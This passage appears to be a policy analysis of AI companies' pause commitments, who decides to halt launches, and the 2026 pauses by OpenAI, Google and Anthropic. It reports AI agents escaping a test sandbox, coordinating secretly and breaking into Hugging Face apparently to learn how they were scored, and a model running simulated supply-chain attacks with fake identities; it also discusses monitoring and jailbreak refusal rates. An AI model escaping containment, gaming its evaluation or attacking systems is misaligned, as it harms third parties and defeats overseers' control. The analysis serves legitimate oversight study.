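The episode shows that a leading developer will sometimes slow down without waiting for its main rival. It provides little evidence about x, because estimating x would require knowing what Anthropic and other rivals would have done if OpenAI had carried on. OpenAI also continued with smaller runs during the pause, so the episode wouldn't reveal the effect of a complete stop.

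Some of the careful developer's disadvantage also comes from safety measures other than pausing. The eWeek article *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that keeping increasingly autonomous models contained may require substantial computing resources. A developer that spends those resources falls behind one that doesn't, even if neither ever pauses. It would be a mistake to count that disadvantage as an effect of the pause when estimating x.

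Researchers could get better evidence of a pause's effects by comparing rivals' release dates, safety testing and fundraising before and after it. Rivals could also disclose whether they had changed their plans in response. Some of the most important effects, such as whether a pause made legislation more likely, would still be hard to measure.

For now, the developer that wants to continue makes the estimate. It benefits from a high x, which excuses it from stopping. Even if it is sincere, it may find the evidence for a high x more convincing than it should. Williams and Freund saw a similar problem in Anthropic's old exception, which they thought would encourage the company to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. Anthropic must explain its comparisons with competitors, which at least lets outsiders criticize the reasoning, but they may be unable to check the facts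 behind it.

### The objection that people relied on the promise

Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made its commitment look more binding than it was. Some critics said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause, though he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He said he had seen few specific examples of promises that individuals had relied on.

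The old exception is only a partial defence. It allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards once a less careful rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in anticipation of this, without saying that it had happened, so someone who had read the exception carefully could still have expected the promise to hold in February 2026.

Karnofsky thought waiting would have been worse. If Anthropic had kept the promise until it became inconvenient and then used the exception, other companies might have learned that they could discard such commitments under pressure. He also thought the old rules were already distorting the company's work.

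Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They considered three options: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and using the exception, or openly dropping it and adding other measures. They preferred the third because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that the company would pause.

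Their argument is persuasive if those were the only choices, but Anthropic could also have promised a pause long enough to finish an urgent piece of safety work and too short for rivals to gain much. Williams and Freund themselves thought it could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

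### The objection that every developer can say the same

Any developer can regard itself as the careful one. If each continues because it distrusts the others, they may all take a risk that none of them wanted. The table extends the earlier example to two similar developers, again starting from a total risk of 10%. Each can remove 1 percentage point by pausing, but if only one pauses, the other adds 1.5 points.

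| | Second developer pauses | Second developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| First developer pauses | 8% | 10.5% |
| First developer continues | 10.5% | 10% |

If both developers care only about total risk, each should pause if it expects the other to pause, and continue if it expects the other to continue. Both would prefer a risk of 8% to one of 10%, but each needs some assurance that the other will pause. In its second scenario, Anthropic offers a kind of assurance by promising not to fall below the standard of competitors that can show they are careful. But if every company made the same promise and none was yet careful, none would have promised to move first.

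The assurance does not need to be very strong. If the first developer believes the second will pause with probability p, the expected risk is 10.5 − 2.5p if the first pauses and 10 + 0.5p if it continues. Pausing is better when p is greater than one in six. If a lone pause added 4 points instead of 1.5, p would have to be greater than three in eight. In either case, a developer that waited for "strong evidence" about its competitors would sometimes continue when pausing had the lower expected risk. The calculation assumes that the two decide independently. If the first developer's pause made the second more likely to stop, the case for pausing would be stronger.

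Karnofsky rejected this picture of the industry. He said that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, which implies that p is close to zero for them. He also doubted that a lone pause would alert governments. He expected it to make Anthropic look deluded in the current political climate and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund thought that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and might have prompted others to work on the shared problem.

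This disagreement matters most because the same event could raise x or lower it. The effect probably depends largely on the evidence a company can publish when it stops. A pause is much harder to dismiss as a technical problem or a publicity exercise when the company also demonstrates what the model can do. Karnofsky accepted that a lone pause might become the best choice in some future circumstances, but he didn't think anyone could specify those circumstances well enough in advance to make a promise.

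Profits make the problem worse. A developer that would earn billions by continuing while its rival stops may continue even if it knows that pausing together would lower the total risk. In that case, assurance that the rival will pause isn't enough, and someone has to change the incentives.

### The objection that the exception removes the pressure to prepare

A company that must stop if it lacks adequate safeguards has a strong reason to build them early. If it can continue because its rivals are careless, its safety staff can no longer cite the threat of a stop when they ask for money, computing power or a product delay. Anthropic's history supports this objection, since the company credits its former policy with pushing it to develop better filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

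Karnofsky agreed that the policy had helped, but he thought most of the pressure came from the goal being public and having the support of the company's leaders. Staff wanted to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. He thought this pressure works best when a goal is ambitious but achievable, as it was for the filters. He considered protection against the best state-backed attackers an impossible goal, so staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline was far away.

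Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to supply more useful goals. The company publicly grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. Karnofsky conceded that possible embarrassment is a weaker incentive than possibly having to stop training, but he hoped more realistic goals would make up for it. Williams and Freund also valued the roadmap, though they noted that Anthropic sets the goals and judges the results itself. They still thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

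Williams and Freund also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, could cite the change as a reason to weaken their own commitments without copying the roadmap or the Risk Reports. But the new policy could also lead companies to improve their safeguards. Under the third scenario in Appendix A, Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, and Williams and Freund encouraged others to make the same promise. Such promises should spread cheap improvements quickly, but they do little to spread expensive ones, which companies are most tempted to put off.

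### Rules for every developer

If developers won't pause mainly because their rivals might continue, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all. Anthropic recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It wants countries to align their rules, including the standard of evidence, and to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Until such laws exist, auditors and standards organisations could review the arguments voluntarily.

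A shared system could also make safety easier. Anthropic says that developers under a credible shared system would not have to guard their model weights against one another. Each could then plan its security around attackers outside the system.

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for such rules. They reason that if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic's own logic makes regulation matter more than anything it can put in its policy, and they thought the company was doing less to promote regulation than this requires. Anthropic has set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that become stricter as risks increase.

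Karnofsky observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than to require something new. If companies won't pause until the law makes everyone pause, they and lawmakers may therefore be waiting for each other. A voluntary pause, even a short one, could help break the deadlock by showing lawmakers that a pause is practical.

OpenAI has called on governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". It also wants common ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and rules that preserve meaningful human control. Its proposal addresses stopping more directly than Anthropic's recommendation, which is mainly about who should judge a developer's safety argument. The proposals would complement each other, because a common threshold is of little use unless somebody independent decides whether a developer has crossed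 it.

Governments would still have to settle the questions the companies have struggled with, including which tests count and how much proof to require. They would also need to detect secret training runs and decide what to do about developers in countries that don't take part. But a rule can be worthwhile without covering everyone. In the earlier example, a lone pause removed 1 point of risk and added 1.5 through rivals. If a common rule prevented 90% of that added risk, x would fall to 0.15, and the same pause would reduce total risk by 0.85 points.

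## Who decides

Until governments set common rules, people inside each company decide when to stop, and they may disagree. Suppose a company has a new model that can guide people with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. The company's assessors find that the misuse filter fails too often and advise against release. The chief executive thinks the remaining risk is small and wants to launch next week. Whether the company releases the model then depends on who else has to approve the launch and who hears about the assessors' objection.

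### Executive responsibility under NIST

NIST does not name an office that can order a stop. Under outcome Govern 2.1, an organisation documents who is responsible for managing AI risks and how those people communicate. Under Govern 2.3, its executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. NIST reasons that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

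In the example, the chief executive can overrule the assessors and still follow the framework. NIST lets an organisation choose a stricter rule, such as a veto for its chief risk officer, which would also satisfy Govern 2.1. NIST also asks organisations to tell affected communities about incidents and errors. A disagreement before a launch is neither, so the public would probably not hear about it unless the model later caused harm.

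Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with the Playbook's advice that go/no-go decisions should be independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. Executives often have more money and reputation at stake in a launch than anyone else in the company.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course.

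The chief executive in the example could therefore launch against the group's advice. They also wouldn't have to wait for it, because OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster".

Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, whose one-year terms it can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group could recommend a launch even if most members wanted to stop it. The group also tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours a narrower release over no release.

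The group has more influence earlier on. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI uses these to set its thresholds. The group also decides unclear cases of whether the framework covers a model. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a stop would therefore benefit from a group that took a narrow view of the threats.

Once the chief executive approves a launch, only the board can stop it. But OpenAI doesn't promise to notify the board whenever leadership rejects the group's advice. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask questions, so it would probably learn of a long dispute, but it might miss one that lasted a week. If the board learned of the dispute only after the launch, it would have to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

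The board's power can also be difficult to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave. The dispute showed how much a board depends on the staff accepting its decision, although it was not about a stop under the framework, which OpenAI had not yet published.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment, but not its advisory group's recommendation. It could explain why leadership considered the safeguards adequate without mentioning that the group disagreed. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could learn of a disagreement more easily than the public could.

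### Anthropic's two decision-makers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Internal experts first assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it.

Anthropic has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. But the officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so the most natural reading is that the launch in the example can't go ahead without the officer's consent. This potentially gives the officer more power than OpenAI's whole advisory group. However, the policy doesn't say who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them, and an officer whom the chief executive could replace would find it hard to keep withholding consent.

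If the officer sides with the chief executive, the model can go ahead. After they approve a Risk Report, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic described the Trust in 2023 as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its board. If the feedback included the assessors' objections, they would therefore reach people outside management without anyone having to ask for them.

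The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The chief executive in the example thinks the risk itself is small, so they don't have to approve it. They would if the chief executive conceded that the risk was high but argued that rivals' models already posed it. The rule checks the argument companies are most likely to abuse, but it also gives executives a reason to describe a risk as low. Anthropic doesn't say who judges whether marginal risk played a "major role", though the officer's duties include interpreting the policy.

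If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require the same approval and notification steps for this analysis. Under the policy, such a release may need consent only from the chief executive and the officer. The board could presumably still intervene under its ordinary powers, although Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't mention reversing a decision.

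The public would eventually see Anthropic's explanation of whether the benefits justified the risks. But Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the internal feedback, so readers might not learn that the company's own experts had advised against the launch.

### Google DeepMind after the reorganisation

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision on external deployment to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a committee, a senior executive or several bodies in turn. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave three examples of bodies that would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It is unconfirmed which of them, if any, would settle a dispute today. Google (2026) also describes a more general process in which experts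 check before launch that models and products meet the company's standards.

Taken literally, the rule in version 3.1 is stricter than OpenAI's. If the model in the example has reached a critical capability level, the governance function must find the residual risk acceptable before the chief executive can launch it. How much protection this gives depends on who belongs to the function, since members who report to the executive who wants the launch may not resist for long.

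In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that if a model was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "we would not be launching". She added that no model had reached that point. Google treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a low-risk restricted release, not a public deployment. An executive who couldn't get approval for a full launch might therefore still be able to give some outside users access to the model.

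Soon afterwards, on 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who would presumably settle any dispute that the unit couldn't. Kavukcuoglu also took over under commercial pressure, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models.

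Google then planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs division in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) noted that this would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported a further fear that the team would lose access.

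The move changed whom the team reports to, but there is no sign that it changed the formal rule about who approves a launch, and Google had not issued a new edition of the framework by late September. In principle, the move could help, since the assessors would no longer work for the unit that builds the models and wants to release them. But a division responsible for Google's relations with governments has its own reason to dislike a finding that a Google model is dangerous. Distance from the builders also makes assessment harder, because assessors need early access to unfinished models and to the engineers who understand them. A team that sees a model only shortly before launch has less time to find a problem and is under more pressure not to find one.

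The public would probably have more trouble learning of a disagreement at Google than at Anthropic or OpenAI. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London employees over legally binding limits on what they can say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described researchers who wanted release from their non-disclosure agreements. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Google also aims to alert the authorities to unmitigated risks, but it may see nothing to report if its governance function has just declared the risk acceptable.

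### Outside review

An outside reviewer could tell the public, or at least the board, that a company's assessors had raised a valid concern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep outside review mostly optional. OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available, and its Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion. In a 2025 report to the OECD, Google said it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a critical level.

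Anthropic requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each make that finding, so management can't prevent a review by denying that the redactions matter.

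Management has more control over deciding whether a model has passed the threshold, because the rule applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has. Anthropic's November statement to investors relied partly on models it had not yet built, so the company could argue that none of its existing models yet required a review. The Trust's power to request a review of any Risk Report matters most in a case like this.

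A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns, including any about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

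But the review comes too late to prevent a launch. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board got the report, and management will usually have made its decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. That would make the reviews much more useful when the board and the Trust have to approve the report.

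A reviewer with private access can add to a company's own risk assessment, as METR did for Anthropic. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

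The reason for the low risk matters as much as the conclusion. Good safeguards might also work for the next model, but if the models were safe because they weren't capable enough to do great damage, that protection shrinks with every improvement. In its own recommendations, Anthropic accepts that an early safety argument may rely heavily on limited capabilities, but it calls for more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

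METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct the overly favourable impression that the public report gave, but it had no power to delay a model, and its review appeared about three months after the date to which Anthropic's conclusion applied.

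### Who can change the rules

A chief executive who can't get approval under the rules may try to change them. At OpenAI, a proposed rule change goes through the same process as a launch. The Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive who wants to release the model in the example could therefore also approve raising the threshold it has crossed.

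Anthropic makes it harder to change its policy than to approve a model under it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of what changed, but it can do so on the day the change takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

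In 2026 the board approved changes that strengthened oversight, but it also approved ending the general promise to pause, so requiring its approval did not keep the policy stable. The requirement mainly means that more people share responsibility for removing a trigger for pausing.

Google DeepMind wrote its framework voluntarily and can rewrite it, as it did when it dropped the first edition's rule on pausing.

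A company can raise its own risk tolerance, even though it can't change NIST's clause on when development and deployment should cease. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, so the executives who want to continue may be the same people who approve the increase.

One remedy would be to judge each model by the rules in force when its testing began. A company could still correct a badly designed threshold, but only for later models. It would therefore sometimes have to hold back a model under a rule that everyone now considers mistaken. Anthropic, for example, came to think this of its original threshold for models that can copy themselves. Allowing exceptions with the consent of both the board and an outside reviewer would deal with most such cases.

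### Speed, information and conflicts of interest

There are good reasons to let executives decide. They can act within hours, while a board may need days to meet and understand the evidence. They also know things that assessors may not, such as how soon a better filter will be ready or which customers depend on a model. And if one person makes a bad decision, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas committee members can blame one another.

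The need for speed is a stronger reason for a power to stop work than for a power to continue it. When an OpenAI agent escaped its environment in September 2026, the company needed someone who could halt the work at once. A launch is rarely so urgent. In the example, waiting another week for the board would cost some revenue, while a mistaken launch could help someone make a weapon. Under OpenAI's fast track for rapidly developing risks, the advisory group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response. A company could similarly let any senior safety official order a temporary halt, and require wider agreement to lift it.

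The argument that executives know more is stronger, but they can share what they know. A board that receives both the assessors' objections and the chief executive's reply may be better informed than either side alone. Directors also have less at stake personally, but they aren't neutral, because they answer for the company's finances, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. The main reason to involve a body such as the Trust is that its members don't profit from a launch.

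Adding a second decision-maker helps only if that person thinks independently. Suppose a chief executive would approve 20% of models with inadequate safeguards, and a safety officer would make the same mistake equally often. If their errors are independent and both must agree, only 4% of such models get through. If the officer follows the chief executive half the time, the figure rises to 12%. If the officer always follows the chief executive, it returns to 20%.

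The extra check also delays some safe models. If each of the two would independently reject 10% of models with adequate safeguards, together they would hold back 19%. That may be too many if the models only write advertising copy. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, delaying a safe one by a few weeks does far less harm than releasing a dangerous one, so the chief executive should need the consent of someone they can't dismiss.

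## The pauses and restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a leading model between July and November 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training and delayed a model called Astra, Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, and Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
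| Stated reason | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical cyber capability | Safety concerns about Gemini 4 Argon | A higher standard of security and alignment for the next model |
| What stopped | Some training for two weeks, the largest planned run until 28 August, and Astra's release | Release to the general public | Pretraining for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models |
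| What continued | Smaller runs, and Astra work that met stricter controls | Access for vetted users | Other research, and use of existing models |
| What lets work resume | New security requirements, and safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | A finding that the residual risk is acceptable | Enough progress on security and alignment, and better misuse filters |
| Did the company's policy require it? | Partly | It required a review | No |

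### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board of their own, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

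Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI's testing procedure turned off the safeguards that protect its released models. Later tests led OpenAI to believe those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That is reassuring about its products, but less so about its research, which depends on testing models without them.

OpenAI paused even though version 2 of its framework did not call for a halt, since the company had not yet placed any model at Critical. It immediately cut off some research uses of its frontier models, then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, extend its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training.

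Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited a source who said the incident had set off a broader change in how AI laboratories thought about scaling up safely. By then Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

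### Astra from suspicion to release

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

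On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. It said the new security standards had imposed great costs and delays on its research. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

OpenAI also described a rule for stopping individual jobs. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job. This rule clearly calls for stopping work when there is doubt, unlike version 2 of the framework.

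OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and said in the same announcement that the safeguards minimised the risk of severe harm enough to release it.

OpenAI's evidence covered both misuse and misalignment. In tests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got through. If each attempt had that chance independently, someone who tried five times would have more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also has classifiers and account monitoring to catch such people, so the refusal rate understates its protection, but the announcement doesn't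 give a failure rate for all the safeguards combined.

To test for misalignment, OpenAI built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation gave models very hard or impossible tasks and measured how often they tried to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. How strongly a result of zero suggests a low true rate depends on the number of trials. Zero in 100 trials, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

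An outside test soon produced a worse result. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported on 29 September that the model had created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, though it touched no real systems. The AI Security Institute's scenarios differed from OpenAI's, so the institute's 29.2% and OpenAI's zero can both be correct. But the difference in results means that good behaviour in a test modelled on the last incident may not carry over to other situations.

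OpenAI both delayed and restricted the release. It planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The company later released the model as GPT-6 Astra and followed it in mid-November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

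### Whether OpenAI followed its halt instruction

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" its framework. The framework is stricter for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI can argue that the instruction did not yet apply in August, because it had found only that it couldn't rule out Critical. When it made the designation on 1 September, it already considered the safeguards good enough for release, so on this view it never had to halt.

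That defence is weak if Astra already had the ability in early August, which is likely. OpenAI learned more about the model over those weeks, but it published nothing to suggest that Astra crossed the threshold only at the end of the month. A halt that begins when the investigation ends would not cover the most uncertain period.

OpenAI restricted work during that period but did not halt all development. It continued smaller training runs and Astra work that met the new controls. This does not satisfy a literal reading of "halt", but it may satisfy a more lenient one, in which work can continue wherever the required controls are already in place.

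The lenient reading fits the rule's purpose, but it still requires OpenAI to have specified the Critical standard that version 2 left undefined. By 1 September, OpenAI had said that its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. It described the controls and some test results but did not state a passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell how bad the results would have had to be for the halt to continue.

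OpenAI therefore acted broadly in line with the purpose of its instruction but did not carry out the halt it describes. The delay to the largest run is the best evidence that the restrictions had some effect. OpenAI accepted that setback before it had formally classified Astra as Critical.

### An outside check on the Critical rating

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute published a test relevant to whether the rating was right. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's staff had reviewed the network's security and had not planted a way in, so a model had to find one itself.

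According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The test fairly closely matches one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical, which is carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed, so the test separated the two levels as expected under the framework. The institute said the result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

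The result is limited because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. Zero Energy is also only one network, so even 12 successes out of 12 don't measure how often Astra would break into others. An outsider could reasonably want a corrected rerun before treating the test as conclusive, though Sol's failures make it unlikely that the network was simply easy to break into.

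The institute ran the test with the cyber safeguards off. It therefore checked OpenAI's judgement about what Astra can do, but not its judgement about whether the safeguards would stop people from using that ability, which mattered most for release. The test also came three months after OpenAI had made both judgements. It could still influence how companies defend themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

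### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted only the release of its model. On 30 September, it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and give access only to vetted users, as reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, Google published a model card, a document summarising a model's abilities, tests and limits. Google said there that it could not rule out that Argon had reached two of the company's capability levels.

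Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework requires a review of the residual risk once a model has reached a critical capability level. For most levels, it doesn't specify what should happen when Google can't rule out that a model has reached the level. But such a model would probably have passed an alert threshold and required a response plan, and a restricted release is a natural plan.

The framework required Google to examine the risk, and probably to prepare a response, but let the company choose the restriction. Google could have released Argon widely if its governance function had accepted the risk. The decision to limit access fits what Helen King told Axios that summer about not launching without appropriate safeguards.

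The decision was hard for outsiders to assess because vetted users could get access nearly two weeks before the public could read the model card. Google's framework allows this kind of early access for trusted testers. An assessment made after a first release comes too late to inform that release, though it can still guide a wider one.

Google's framework did not require the company to stop training Argon or using it for routine work, as long as the weights were secure. Neither Google nor OpenAI could rule out that its model was dangerous, but only OpenAI's framework has a level at which such doubt might lead to a halt in training. As of early December, a general release of Argon is unconfirmed.

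### Anthropic's delay

According to Axios, when OpenAI disclosed its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause at the company. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral".

Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining of its next model from November to January, primarily to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

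Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei's explanation that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

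The last step is a trial meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Staff can still use it for safety research, and can continue capabilities research with older models.

Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These transfers could matter more than the six-week delay itself, which would achieve little if nobody used it to fix the problem.

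Some readers doubted that the pause was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic would be presenting an ordinary gap between runs as a sacrifice. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the staff transfers as evidence that Anthropic was giving something up.

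If company records show that Anthropic had reserved chips and staff for a November start, the delay was real. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be able to check, because Anthropic has given them what it calls "employee-like access".

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. This is evidence that a company can pause without losing its investors, but it is weak, because the delay was short and rumours were circulating that weekend that Anthropic had made an AI breakthrough against encryption.

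### Whether Anthropic's policy required the delay

Under version 3.4 of its policy, the latest confirmed edition, Anthropic promises a delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only if it has a clear lead or its competitors can all show that their risks are contained. Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met that threshold, so whether the promise applied depended on its competitors.

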